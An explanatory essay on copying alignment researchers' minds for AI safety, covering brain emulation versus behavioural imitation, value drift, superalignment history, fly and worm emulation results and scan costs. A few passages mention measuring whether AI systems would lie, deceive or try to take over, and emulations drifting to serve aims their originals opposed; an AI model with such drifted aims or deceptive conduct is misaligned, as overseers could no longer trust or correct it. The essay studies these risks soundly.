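# Copying a person's thinking for AI safety: brain emulation, behavioural imitation, and whether values and judgement survive

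## What does it mean to copy a person's thinking, and why do it for AI safety?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Few people do it, and they may not finish before someone builds an AI system more capable than they are. Some proposals would address this shortage by copying the researchers. In the simplest version, a developer chooses an alignment researcher whose skill and motives other people trust, makes a program that thinks as she does, and runs thousands of copies, or runs it far faster than a living brain, until the alignment problem is solved. The 2023 dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, about a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, opens with the same idea of running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive.

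A copy is any program meant to think or decide as a particular living person, the original, does, however it was made. Engineers who build an AI system from scratch have to give it both competence and decent aims, and nobody has a reliable way to check the aims of a system smarter than its makers. A good copy would instead have the competence and aims of a person whom others already know. No one has yet emulated a human brain, so claims about that approach rest on arguments and estimates. Language models that imitate particular people do exist, and researchers can check them against data.

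### Emulation, imitation and human-like AI

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning the structure of one particular brain in detail, then building a software model so faithful that it behaves essentially as that brain would. On their account, the engineers need a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but they need not understand why a piece of cortex is organised as it is.

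They also separate emulation from simulation, and the difference matters for everything that copying is supposed to achieve. Write a brain as a system with an internal state x that changes under an input I, and with an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A program with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Strictly, no program could do either for long, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By this standard, an emulated researcher should give an answer that the original might have given, even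 if it isn't the one she would have given on a particular occasion.

The closest thing to an example is the attempt to emulate *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. By the time of the 2023 dialogue, several groups had worked on this for over ten years without finishing.

In behavioural imitation, a developer trains a program, called an imitation learner, to predict what a person would say or do from records of what that person has said or done. Michael Cohen's 2019 proposal *Just Imitate Humans?* describes an example. A group of people in a house with a computer are shown images, videos and audio files, and what they type in response is recorded. Without anyone examining their brains, a program is trained to produce the same keystrokes with about the same probabilities, and training stops once it does so well enough. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the program is trained to match the output O, and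 the rule F it learns may look nothing like the person's own rule f. That may be harmless while the inputs resemble the recorded ones. Under distribution shift, when the program meets situations unlike those in its training, two systems with matching records can behave differently.

Other AI is human-like in general but doesn't copy any particular person. An ordinary chatbot, for example, writes like a person because it learned from the text of a vast number of people. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, then co-leader of an alignment team at OpenAI, told the podcast host Filan that such models can draw on the whole range of what people have written, which an individual typically cannot. That may help with ideas, but it also means there is no original person, so nobody can ask whether that person would have given the same answer.

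These categories overlap in practice. A digital twin is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. It imitates an individual but is built on a general human-like model, which presumably fills the gaps where the personal data are thin. One project proposed in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* report (2023) would combine imitation with scanning. Its proposers want to film and record a mouse for its whole life, fit an artificial neural network to the recordings, and then scan the animal's brain wiring to check the result. They would count the project a success if the model of a two-year-old mouse matched the real mouse's reactions to new tasks. They estimate it would cost around $10 million.

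### What a copy could keep and what it could lose

Fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original in a given respect. At least five respects matter for safety work. Knowledge and skill are the most visible. Style of reasoning is how a person approaches a problem, including what she tries first and what makes her suspicious. Judgement is how she weighs considerations and decides when no explicit rule settles the matter. Values are what she cares about. Development is how experience keeps changing all of these.

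Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success for brain emulation covers only part of this list. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of the scanned brain's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that brain's more than any other's. A "social role-fit" emulation can do all the tasks of some job normally done by a human, and in the limiting case people who know the original cannot tell whether they are reading the emulation's answers or the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and personal identity as further criteria but do not examine them. Values are not named at any level of the scale, though one might hope that they are preserved with the rest.

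Hannah Brock, an invented researcher, has spent fifteen years studying how trained programs can hide what they compute. She tests any claim by building the smallest example that might disprove it. She has twice withheld one of her findings because she thought it would help careless developers more than careful ones, and she never wrote down why. She wants people to keep the power to switch AI systems off. Ten years ago she held different views on several of these matters, and she changed them when experiments contradicted them.

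Suppose a company trains an imitation learner on Brock's papers, code and email. The copy may pick up her knowledge and her trick with small examples, since the record is full of both. But the record holds almost no trace of her judgement about withholding results, because unpublished findings don't appear in it. Her values are also hard to infer, since every message in which she defends the off switch could mean that she cares about human control or, equally well, that she is defending her employer's policy. These two explanations predict the same emails but different behaviour once the copy works for somebody else. If the company deploys a frozen copy, which can respond but cannot learn lastingly from what happens to it, the copy might match Brock on any question on Monday morning, yet on Friday know nothing of what it worked out on Monday unless someone gives it notes.

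An emulation of Brock would probably fail differently. With a good enough scan, it might start with her memories, habits and scruples intact. But its makers must also get the update rules right. These are the biological rules by which experience changes neurons and synapses, and so memory, skill and character. If they are slightly off, the emulation could be Brock for an afternoon but somebody else after a simulated year, with a worse memory, say, or less patience with people who disagree with her. A change over time in what an agent cares about is called value drift, and a test on the first afternoon would not detect it.

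### Running simulated researchers for a long time

How the copies develop over time matters most in the boldest version of the proposal. A developer makes emulations or very good imitations of the best alignment researchers available and runs them in a closed simulated environment, much faster than real time. At a thousand times human speed, each copy would have a thousand years of thought in one calendar year. The copies think about alignment for as long as they need and write a specification for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. The developer then builds it to their specification.

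Nobody has lived through anything like this, so neither a scan nor a record gives direct evidence of how Brock would reason in year 400, or of whether she would still care about the people outside. The copies would have only the laboratories that the simulation provides, so they would be better suited to problems they can solve by thinking than to ones that need experiments on real systems. At the end, people would have to act on a recommendation backed by more reasoning than they could read.

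Running many copies briefly avoids much of this. Each copy stays close to the person its makers scanned or recorded, and restarting it erases any drift. But no single copy gets deep into a hard problem, and somebody has to divide the work and combine the results.

### How the proposal developed

People first wanted brain emulation for reasons other than AI safety. The 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, and its introduction lists scientific, economic, personal and philosophical reasons: a test bed for neuroscience, the huge economic effect of copyable brains, back-up copies of individuals, and a test of theories of mind. The introduction does not list protection from AI, and mentions AI mainly as a contrast to emulation, because nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

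The other reason came from people worried about AI. They argued roughly that advanced AI is dangerous because it would be powerful and might lack human values. On this view, emulated people would also be powerful, since they could run fast and in many copies, but they would keep the values of the people they came from. They concluded that emulation should arrive before other human-level AI. Emulated people could then check the work of AI systems at a speed and price that biological people cannot match, and the gap in power between AI and its overseers would be smaller. Some added that a world with emulated workers would have less need for other AI.

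The main objection is that the neuroscience needed for emulation might help AI developers find better algorithms, and so bring forward the advanced AI that emulation was meant to precede. The argument also relies on the prediction that emulations would keep human values, but the technology does not exist. Errors in the copying, or the strangeness of life as software, could make early emulations less trustworthy than ordinary people.

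Cohen's 2019 proposal did not rely on neuroscience. He first asked whether enough fast imitations of cooperative people could police the world, rather than do research, and prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. One reader suggested imitating AI safety researchers and letting them solve the remaining problems. Cohen and Marcus Hutter later gave a formal argument for the safety of imitation. Cohen acknowledged from the start that someone would still have to convince every serious laboratory to stick to imitations. Critics also argued that dangerous AI might come first, because an imitation accurate enough to be safe might need more data and computing power than an AI system capable enough to be dangerous. Brain emulation could also arrive after dangerous AI.

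By May 2023, when the Foresight Institute invited thirty researchers to its workshop, people expected AI sooner, and the race between emulation and AI had become the main topic. The organisers described emulation as a way to get software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". They said the strategy requires that AI not arrive too soon, that a concerted effort be able to speed emulation up considerably, and that the hurry not create other risks or ethical problems. Participants repeated the worry that the work might speed up AI, and most agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed a successor. In one talk, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that most emulations would be copies of the most productive humans. This fits awkwardly with the safety case, because a market that selects for productivity does not necessarily select the people one would trust with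 alignment.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a plan with the same goal that did not involve copying a particular person. It promised a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", a solution to the core technical problems within four years, and 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Leike told Filan that the team would automate one type of task after another, rather than replace employees one by one, until machines did 99% or 99.9% of the work, and then scale up by buying more chips. The team would gain confidence in the system by searching for bad behaviour, inspecting its internals, and training deliberately misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them. Much of the confidence in a copied researcher, by contrast, is supposed to come from knowing the person.

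OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the company never gave the team anything close to the promised share and repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The episode is poor evidence about the method, because it never had the resources its proponents thought necessary.

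Anthropic later took up the idea, with Leike among the researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score runs from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full ability. Anthropic reported that two human researchers scored 0.23 in seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results vanished in production. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had its model Claude train other models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, again using public benchmarks to measure the results.

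These agents aren't copies of any person, and they already do some alignment research. That weakens the case for copying a person on problems where a measurement can show whether a method works. The case still holds for the part of the job that Leike called vague and confusing, where experts disagree about which direction is promising and someone has to decide what to try next. A developer would want Brock's judgement for that part, if a program could have it.

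Leike also distinguished measuring how much a system helps with alignment research from measuring whether it would lie, deceive or try to take over. The same distinction applies to copies. A copy is able if it can do the original's work, including the parts that no rule covers, and trustworthy if it cares about what the original cares about and will go on doing so. A frozen imitation of Brock could be honest but too limited to finish anything, while an emulation with faulty update rules could do brilliant work for a cause she would have opposed.

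## What must a brain emulation capture to decide as the original did?

An emulation of Brock, the invented researcher, would have to contain whatever in her brain made her withhold two findings. Nobody can identify the physical features responsible. Neuroscientists agree that the wiring between neurons matters, but they disagree about how much else a copy needs, such as the proteins at each junction in that wiring, the brain's other cells, and the slow processes by which a brain changes itself.

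### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts while the animal is alive. Researchers record the activity of its neurons, often with a molecule that glows when a cell is active. They may also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch which others respond. These recordings provide information about the cells' behaviour that no wiring map contains, and researchers later check the model against them.

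The remaining steps need a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows every neuron's branches from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another.

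Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules at synapses. Expansion microscopy can show particular proteins there, using fluorescent labels to mark them and swelling the tissue until a light microscope can pick out single synapses.

Modellers then write equations for the neurons. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is the voltage it settles at when no signal arrives, I is the incoming current, R is the cell's resistance, and τ is a constant that sets how fast charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The voltage of each neuron it connects to then rises or falls by an amount that depends on the synapse. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels that let ions through its membrane.

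Finally, the modellers connect the program to a body and surroundings, since an animal's movements change what it senses next. An emulated desk researcher could perhaps manage with a crude body, but the modellers would still have to supply the hormones and other signals that a body sends to the brain.

All this assumes that a brain keeps what matters after its activity stops. There is decent evidence that long-term memories survive such a pause. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites patients who still have their memories after surgeons cool them so deeply that their brains fall electrically silent. But the paper also describes how the tiny spines on which many synapses sit disappear from some neurons in the cold and grow back in the same places on rewarming. Something other than the spines must therefore store their positions, and a scan of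 a cold brain might miss it.

Worms provide a more direct test. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, worms that had learned a response before being frozen still showed it after revival. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and nobody has independently repeated it.

### Receptor proteins and glia

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about his plan, Dalrymple argues that an emulation can ignore most of the material in a brain. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, a chemical can't diffuse much further than across the gap at a synapse, so any signal that travels further must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. He concludes that the processing behind a thought happens in membranes and synapses, and that the emulation can omit the chemical marks on DNA, the networks of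 genes that regulate one another, and the microtubules inside cells.

Dalrymple thinks an emulation would need more than a wiring map. Neurons' membranes are full of proteins that turn an incoming chemical into an electrical signal, then shape that signal and end it. He bets that at least dozens of kinds differ enough to matter, because some excite, some inhibit, and they vary in speed and in the ions they respond to. Modellers would need to know the density of each kind all over each neuron, because two synapses of the same shape could have quite different effects.

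The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested an easier method, in which software recognises each neuron's type from its shape and looks up how its synapses behave. This would work if the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron and each type behaves in roughly the same way at every synapse. Dalrymple finds this unlikely because he thinks much of what a person remembers lies in the relative numbers of receptors at particular synapses, which can't be worked out from a cell's type. He allows that the size of a synapse might predict its receptors, but testing this would require measuring receptors in samples from every area of the brain.

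Otherwise laboratories must learn to label many proteins in the same tissue. They could repeatedly wash out one set of fluorescent tags and add another, though the sample might not survive. Or they could build tags of several colours that work like barcodes. In 2023 Dalrymple put the chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker at about 70%.

He put the figure at about 30% for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Another participant objected that glia influence both the synapses and the speed at which signals travel along neurons, so the speed argument doesn't exclude them. Another suggestion was that glia do a sizeable share of the brain's computation, but slowly. Dalrymple answered that glia probably compute with their own membrane proteins, and that any scan of the brain would include them anyway. That may solve the imaging problem, but modelling glia remains an open problem because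 relatively few people study them, so the equations for them are uncertain.

Neuroscientists are divided on how much information could be recovered from a preserved brain. In 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular detail. A majority also thought that reading a memory from a scan would require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some instances. The first result may seem to count against Dalrymple's view of receptors, but the two are consistent if memories lie in the strengths of synapses and a synapse's strength can be determined only from its molecules.

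Respondents next considered a brain preserved perfectly by chemical fixation followed by cold storage. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median represents few respondents well. The median chance that an emulation would reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if the modellers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal. To get the higher odds for Brock, somebody would have to record from her cells while she was alive. Researchers can currently record single neurons in people only in clinical settings and in very small patches of brain.

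The survey's response rate was only 12% among memory specialists and 7% among computational neuroscientists. The memory specialists were more pessimistic about decoding memories, with a median estimate of 30% against 50%, though the gap could be chance (p = 0.10). All the questions concerned memory, and a neuroscientist who expects to recover the route through a maze from a preserved brain might still doubt that anyone could recover Brock's reasons for distrusting a result.

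### What changes while a person thinks

One reader of the dialogue objected to the speed argument. The reader wrote that most of what people value in a thinker takes more than five minutes, and that slow thought may depend on slow changes in the brain.

Suppose Brock reads a colleague's draft on Monday. Her neurons fire within milliseconds. Recently active synapses then become stronger or weaker for a fraction of a second to a few minutes. This short-term plasticity may help her keep the start of an argument in mind while she reads the end. Over minutes and hours, some synapses change lastingly (long-term plasticity), and on Friday she remembers the flaw she found. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones, and after a year of such drafts she may notice that kind of flaw at a glance.

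Simplified, the whole system looks like this:

dv/dt = F(v, w, I)

dw/dt = G(v, w, m)

The fast variables v are the voltages. The slow variables w are the strengths of synapses, the numbers of receptors and the connections themselves. I is the input from the senses, and m stands for chemicals such as dopamine, whose level affects how much a synapse changes. F determines what the brain does in the next second, while G is the set of rules for updating w. Dalrymple's argument is about F. He can treat w as constant because it barely changes during a half-second reaction. A good enough scan gives the value of w at one moment, but it reveals very little about G, because a still image doesn't show how the things in it change.

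A frozen copy of Brock is the case G = 0. The dialogue compares it to H.M., a patient who could not form lasting memories of new events after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes in 1953. He could still hold a conversation and recall much of his earlier life. The copy would be worse off in one respect, because H.M. could still improve at manual skills with practice.

It is unclear how long a frozen copy, one without plasticity, could think before the lack mattered. If the reader's suspicion is right, the copy would do well at whatever Brock had practised and fail at reasoning that was new to her. Notes couldn't give it the ease that comes from working with a new idea for a month. Even so, it might meet the current minimum standard for an emulation. The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate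 connectome, a range of cell types, at least simple model neurons and a realistic speed of firing, but not plasticity.

An emulation with the wrong update rule G would be harder to detect than a frozen one, because it would still learn. A synapse that strengthens a hundred times and weakens a hundred times in a week, by equal steps, should end the week as strong as it began. If the copied rule makes each strengthening 2% too large, the synapse will end the week two steps too strong. Brains have ways of correcting such drift, but those are also update rules that the modellers would have to get right.

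The effects might resemble those of a drug. Many psychiatric and recreational drugs change how strongly particular receptors respond, or how long a chemical stays in the synapse, without changing the wiring at first. Some people with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors start to gamble compulsively, although they still remember who they are and how to do their jobs. An emulation in which dopamine had slightly too much effect could change in a similar way. Other errors might make it anxious, slow to learn from failure, or indifferent to work it used to love. A drug's effects usually wear off when the patient stops taking it, but a faulty update rule would keep altering w for as long as the emulation ran. The emulation's makers could undo the damage only by restoring a saved version, which would lose everything the copy had learned since.

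### Copying a brain without understanding it

Like the 2008 roadmap, Dalrymple's plan does not require engineers to understand why a brain is organised as it is. The day after the dialogue appeared, a reader replied with eight examples from biology of why this may fail.

One concerns the release of milk during breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. This pattern is easy to describe from the outside, but Gareth Leng and other researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of single neurons, even though they had unusually easy access to these neurons and knew all along which behaviour the model had to show. Their 2008 model needed neurons that release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs,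 and chemicals that spread through the tissue instead of crossing a synapse.

Another example is taste aversion. An animal that tastes something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that taste, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in a part of the cortex. A new taste sets off two molecular processes inside the neurons, which begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. Someone who characterised these neurons assuming that only the last few seconds matter would get data that made no sense.

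The other six examples concern:

- junctions in the thalamus where three neurons meet and one of them sends signals out through its dendrites;
- the difficulty of simulating two particular circuits even when the modellers know what the circuits do;
- the unfinished emulation of the worm;
- neurons that store information in the cell nucleus by changing which genes are active;
- glia whose gene activity shifts over hours;
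- metabotropic receptors, which start chains of reactions inside a cell that can alter almost anything about it, including its update rules.

The sceptic accepted that an alignment researcher needs neither milk nor taste aversion, but suspected that slow processes of the same kind matter for thought as well. People seem to find an idea easier to use if they last thought of it three hours ago than if they last thought of it yesterday, and a scientist may depend on that. The reader could not name the mechanism. The more general worry is how to know when to stop adding detail. If a model of Brock's brain behaves oddly, engineers who don't know what each part is for can't tell which missing detail is the cause, or whether the oddity is harmless.

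I think the best reply is in Dalrymple's plan, though he wrote it before the objection was raised. He proposed testing the method on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in laboratories and thin enough for a microscope to record the whole clump while it is alive. A team can then slice and scan the same clump, build a model from the scan, and check whether the model reproduces the recorded activity. If it doesn't, the team knows that something is missing without having to understand the clump's function. But an organoid has almost no behaviour, as a participant in the dialogue pointed out. The method could pass a test on one and still miss a process that matters only over hours of thought.

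Others would train an artificial network on recordings instead of modelling the biology, as in the plan to film a mouse for its whole life. This loses much of emulation's appeal. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the loss with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Neural recordings contain more than a diary, but participants in the dialogue thought that a network trained on them might still go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

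If the sceptic is right, emulation may still be possible, but it would come from people who had worked out how the brain learns. They could build altered minds as easily as faithful copies. For example, they could enlarge the cortex or make raising a share price the mind's only drive. The sceptic regretted this and would have preferred a program that runs one kind, clever person and breaks if anyone tampers with it.

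### What models of animal brains can do

Researchers can check these arguments in small animals by mapping the whole nervous system and comparing the model with a living animal. The neuron counts below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, and the rest from Zanichelli and colleagues' full report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | several complete maps | zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
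| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brains imaged, corrections under way | how the eyes hold their position; swimming along with moving surroundings |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete brain and nerve cord | activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | detailed patches of cortex, with connections partly inferred |

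Even the worm C. elegans, whose wiring biologists published in 1986, is hard to emulate. Its nervous system varies less between individuals than those of larger species, but up to half of the synaptic connections can still differ between two worms of the same age. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one by one and recorded the others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. No simulation of the worm includes the neuropeptides, a large family of such chemicals. The most complete simulation, BAAIWorm, has 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and its makers adjusted the synapses until the simulated activity matched recordings. Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They would need recordings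 from about 8,400 worms to extend this to about two minutes.

Defenders of worm emulation blame its limited progress on inadequate tools and funding, and they are partly right. Few people have worked on it, and methods for recording many identified neurons in a moving worm are recent. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution.

### The claim of an uploaded fly

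The company Eon Systems claimed to be much further along. In March 2026 its chief executive announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that a model of a fly's brain was controlling a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". The model covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Andregg listed four ingredients: the map of connections, their strengths as estimated from the number of synapses, a guide to which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. He did not explain in the announcement how the company arrived at 91%. He said the model has no plasticity rules and can't form long-term memories, so by his own account it is a frozen copy. He also said the scan left out the body, so his team chose for themselves which brain activity should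 drive which movement.

The sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it explained that the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on and off. With a body like that, even a random number generator could appear to behave like a fly. The neural activity shown beside the fly in the company's video came from a different model, of the visual system, which its makers had trained on a task. The foundation did agree that it is worth asking how much behaviour follows from wiring alone.

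Researchers at the University of Washington made a similar point with an absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a network based on the worm's wiring to the body of a fly and trained additional networks to translate between the two, and the resulting hybrid walked. Reviewers for the journal eLife agreed that Eon's claim deserved the challenge, since the company had released no paper or code with it, but they also found faults in the rebuttal. The researchers hadn't tried the experiment with shuffled wiring. Worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might really have contributed to the walk. One reviewer asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way on purpose.

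Philip Shiu, whose published brain model Eon used, co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field. He also owns shares in Eon, as the report's online edition discloses.

### A fly that runs on its wiring

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that included the control the reviewers had missed. The team built a model of 172,433 neurons from a scan of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept every parameter at its value in Shiu's earlier model, and trained nothing. In a simulated body, the fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources behind walls and other obstacles. It reached only 18% when the team shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits, and 2% when they replayed the intact fly's leg commands with the senses off. The wiring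 clearly guided the fly to the food, but it did not produce the whole walk, because a fixed rule turned the firing of the leg neurons into steps.

That is better evidence for emulation from structure than anything Eon has shown. The researchers tested 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew, using criteria set beforehand, and seven passed in full. The failures are just as useful. One pathway that didn't pass in full makes a fly jump away from an approaching object. In the model, the sight of the object excited a large neuron called the giant fibre, as it should, but the neuron that works the jumping muscle stayed silent. In a living fly, an electrical junction also links these two neurons, but the wiring map leaves it out. Once the researchers added a substitute by hand, the signal got through. They knew what to add because others had found the junction in real flies. Engineers working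 on a human brain would often lack that knowledge.

Errors in the model's sense of smell support Dalrymple's concern about molecules. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of a group of neurons that matter for learning about smells. In the model, it activated 68% until researchers cut the output of one class of cells to 15% of its original value. Software had also predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases. The prediction was wrong for one influential neuron, which inhibits other neurons in the living fly but excited them in the model.

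Success at a task also does not show that the parts work as they do in the animal. Activating a particular steering neuron turns a real fly towards that neuron's side. In the simulated body, it turned the fly away from that side, but the fly still found its food. An emulation of Brock could likewise reach her usual conclusions for reasons other than hers.

The model can also learn, once its makers supply an update rule. Minnick and colleagues had dopamine weaken certain synapses while the fly smelled an odour, and afterwards the fly turned away from an odour it used to approach. When the smell neurons were left as overactive as they were in the raw scan's version of the model, the learned avoidance spread to other odours whether or not they resembled the first, so a mistake in F kept a reasonable G from working properly.

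This was a new lesson, though, not one the scanned fly had learned in its own life. A participant in the 2023 dialogue suggested teaching a worm where to forage, scanning it, and seeing whether the emulation remembers. None of these worm or fly models has passed such a test.

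## When could a human brain be emulated, and what would it cost to run?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world worked directly on brain emulation in 2025. At that level of effort, a human emulation is probably decades away. People who expect one sooner assume much more funding, or AI systems that can do most of the research.

### A date for a generic brain

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives dates and prices that he himself calls optimistic. He led the project behind the 2025 report, and the essay accompanies it. He thinks a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years if somebody spends about $100 million. If that works, he guesses that a mouse will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he adds that the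 human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. Sandberg's median date is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

Schons's dates are for a generic human brain. He expects modellers to pool data from many individuals, because no single individual will supply enough, and he considers transferring a particular person's memories and personality even more speculative. This is a problem for the safety proposal, because a generic emulation would have no record like Brock's for anyone to judge.

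The price also assumes that equipment gets cheaper. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons extrapolates from today's equipment costs and estimates about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone, even if software does nearly all the proofreading. Having people correct the tracing of a rodent neuron now costs about $1,000. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 trillion. For a $1 billion map, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron. A recent Google tool cuts the human checking about 80-fold.

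### Two estimates for the scan

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple works out the cost of imaging a human brain by expansion microscopy. The brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling the tissue 11-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by about 1,300, to 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane of tissue at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds. So:

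1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³/s = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 600,000 microscopes

600,000 × $200,000 = $120 billion

This leaves out research, staff and running costs.

A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that the scan would cost about $4 billion. Its author posts online as djbinder, whose forum profile lists a doctorate in physics and a job as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. djbinder wrote the main text with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed costings. These costings are rough and best read as orders of magnitude.

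The memo's estimate starts from LICONN, a newer expansion method that researchers used to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. The memo then assumes that somebody combines LICONN's tissue preparation with a microscope that captures 56 times as many points per second, which would reduce the total to 16,000 microscope-years. 16,000 of these microscopes could finish in a year and, at up to $250,000 each, would cost up to $4 billion.

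The two estimates differ more in microscope time than in price, because Dalrymple's microscopes run for ten years. He needs 6 million microscope-years, about 375 times the memo's total. The faster optics account for a factor of 56. Most of the rest comes from LICONN, which covers tissue five to six times as fast as Dalrymple assumed. If the memo's scan also took ten years, it would need 1,600 microscopes, costing $400 million.

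However, nobody has built the instrument that this estimate relies on. The faster microscopes exist, but their resolution is too low to trace every neuron. With today's LICONN equipment, a one-year scan would cost more than Dalrymple's. Technicians can label four to six proteins in one pass, so reading twenty proteins would take about four passes and roughly quadruple the cost.

Dalrymple's total might also fall. Sandberg pointed out in the dialogue that instruments get cheaper as factories make more of them. If the price falls by 20% each time the total number made doubles, the last of 600,000 microscopes, after 19 doublings, would cost 1.4% as much as the first. That overstates the price drop, because manufacturers already make a few hundred such microscopes a year. Counting from the 600th microscope leaves ten doublings and a final price of about 11% of today's.

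Dalrymple's other option is to use X-rays from a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. He estimates that 300 beamlines, at $10 million each or $3 billion in total, could finish in ten years if engineers make the method ten times faster. But X-rays can distinguish very few molecular labels, so this would work only if modellers can infer a synapse's receptors from its shape.

Learning the update rules would require a separate research programme, in which laboratories grow neurons, stimulate them, and then preserve them to see which molecules changed. By djbinder's figures, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, because nobody has tried to learn the full update rules of even one type of neuron.

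### The cost of an hour's thought

Suppose Brock's emulation exists and somebody has to pay for the computers. The memo measures these in H100s, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, and its central estimate is 20,000 of them or their equivalent. At $2 per chip per hour:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

That is about $350 million a year. The memo's author expects the emulation to run at one to five times human speed, so an hour of Brock's thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000.

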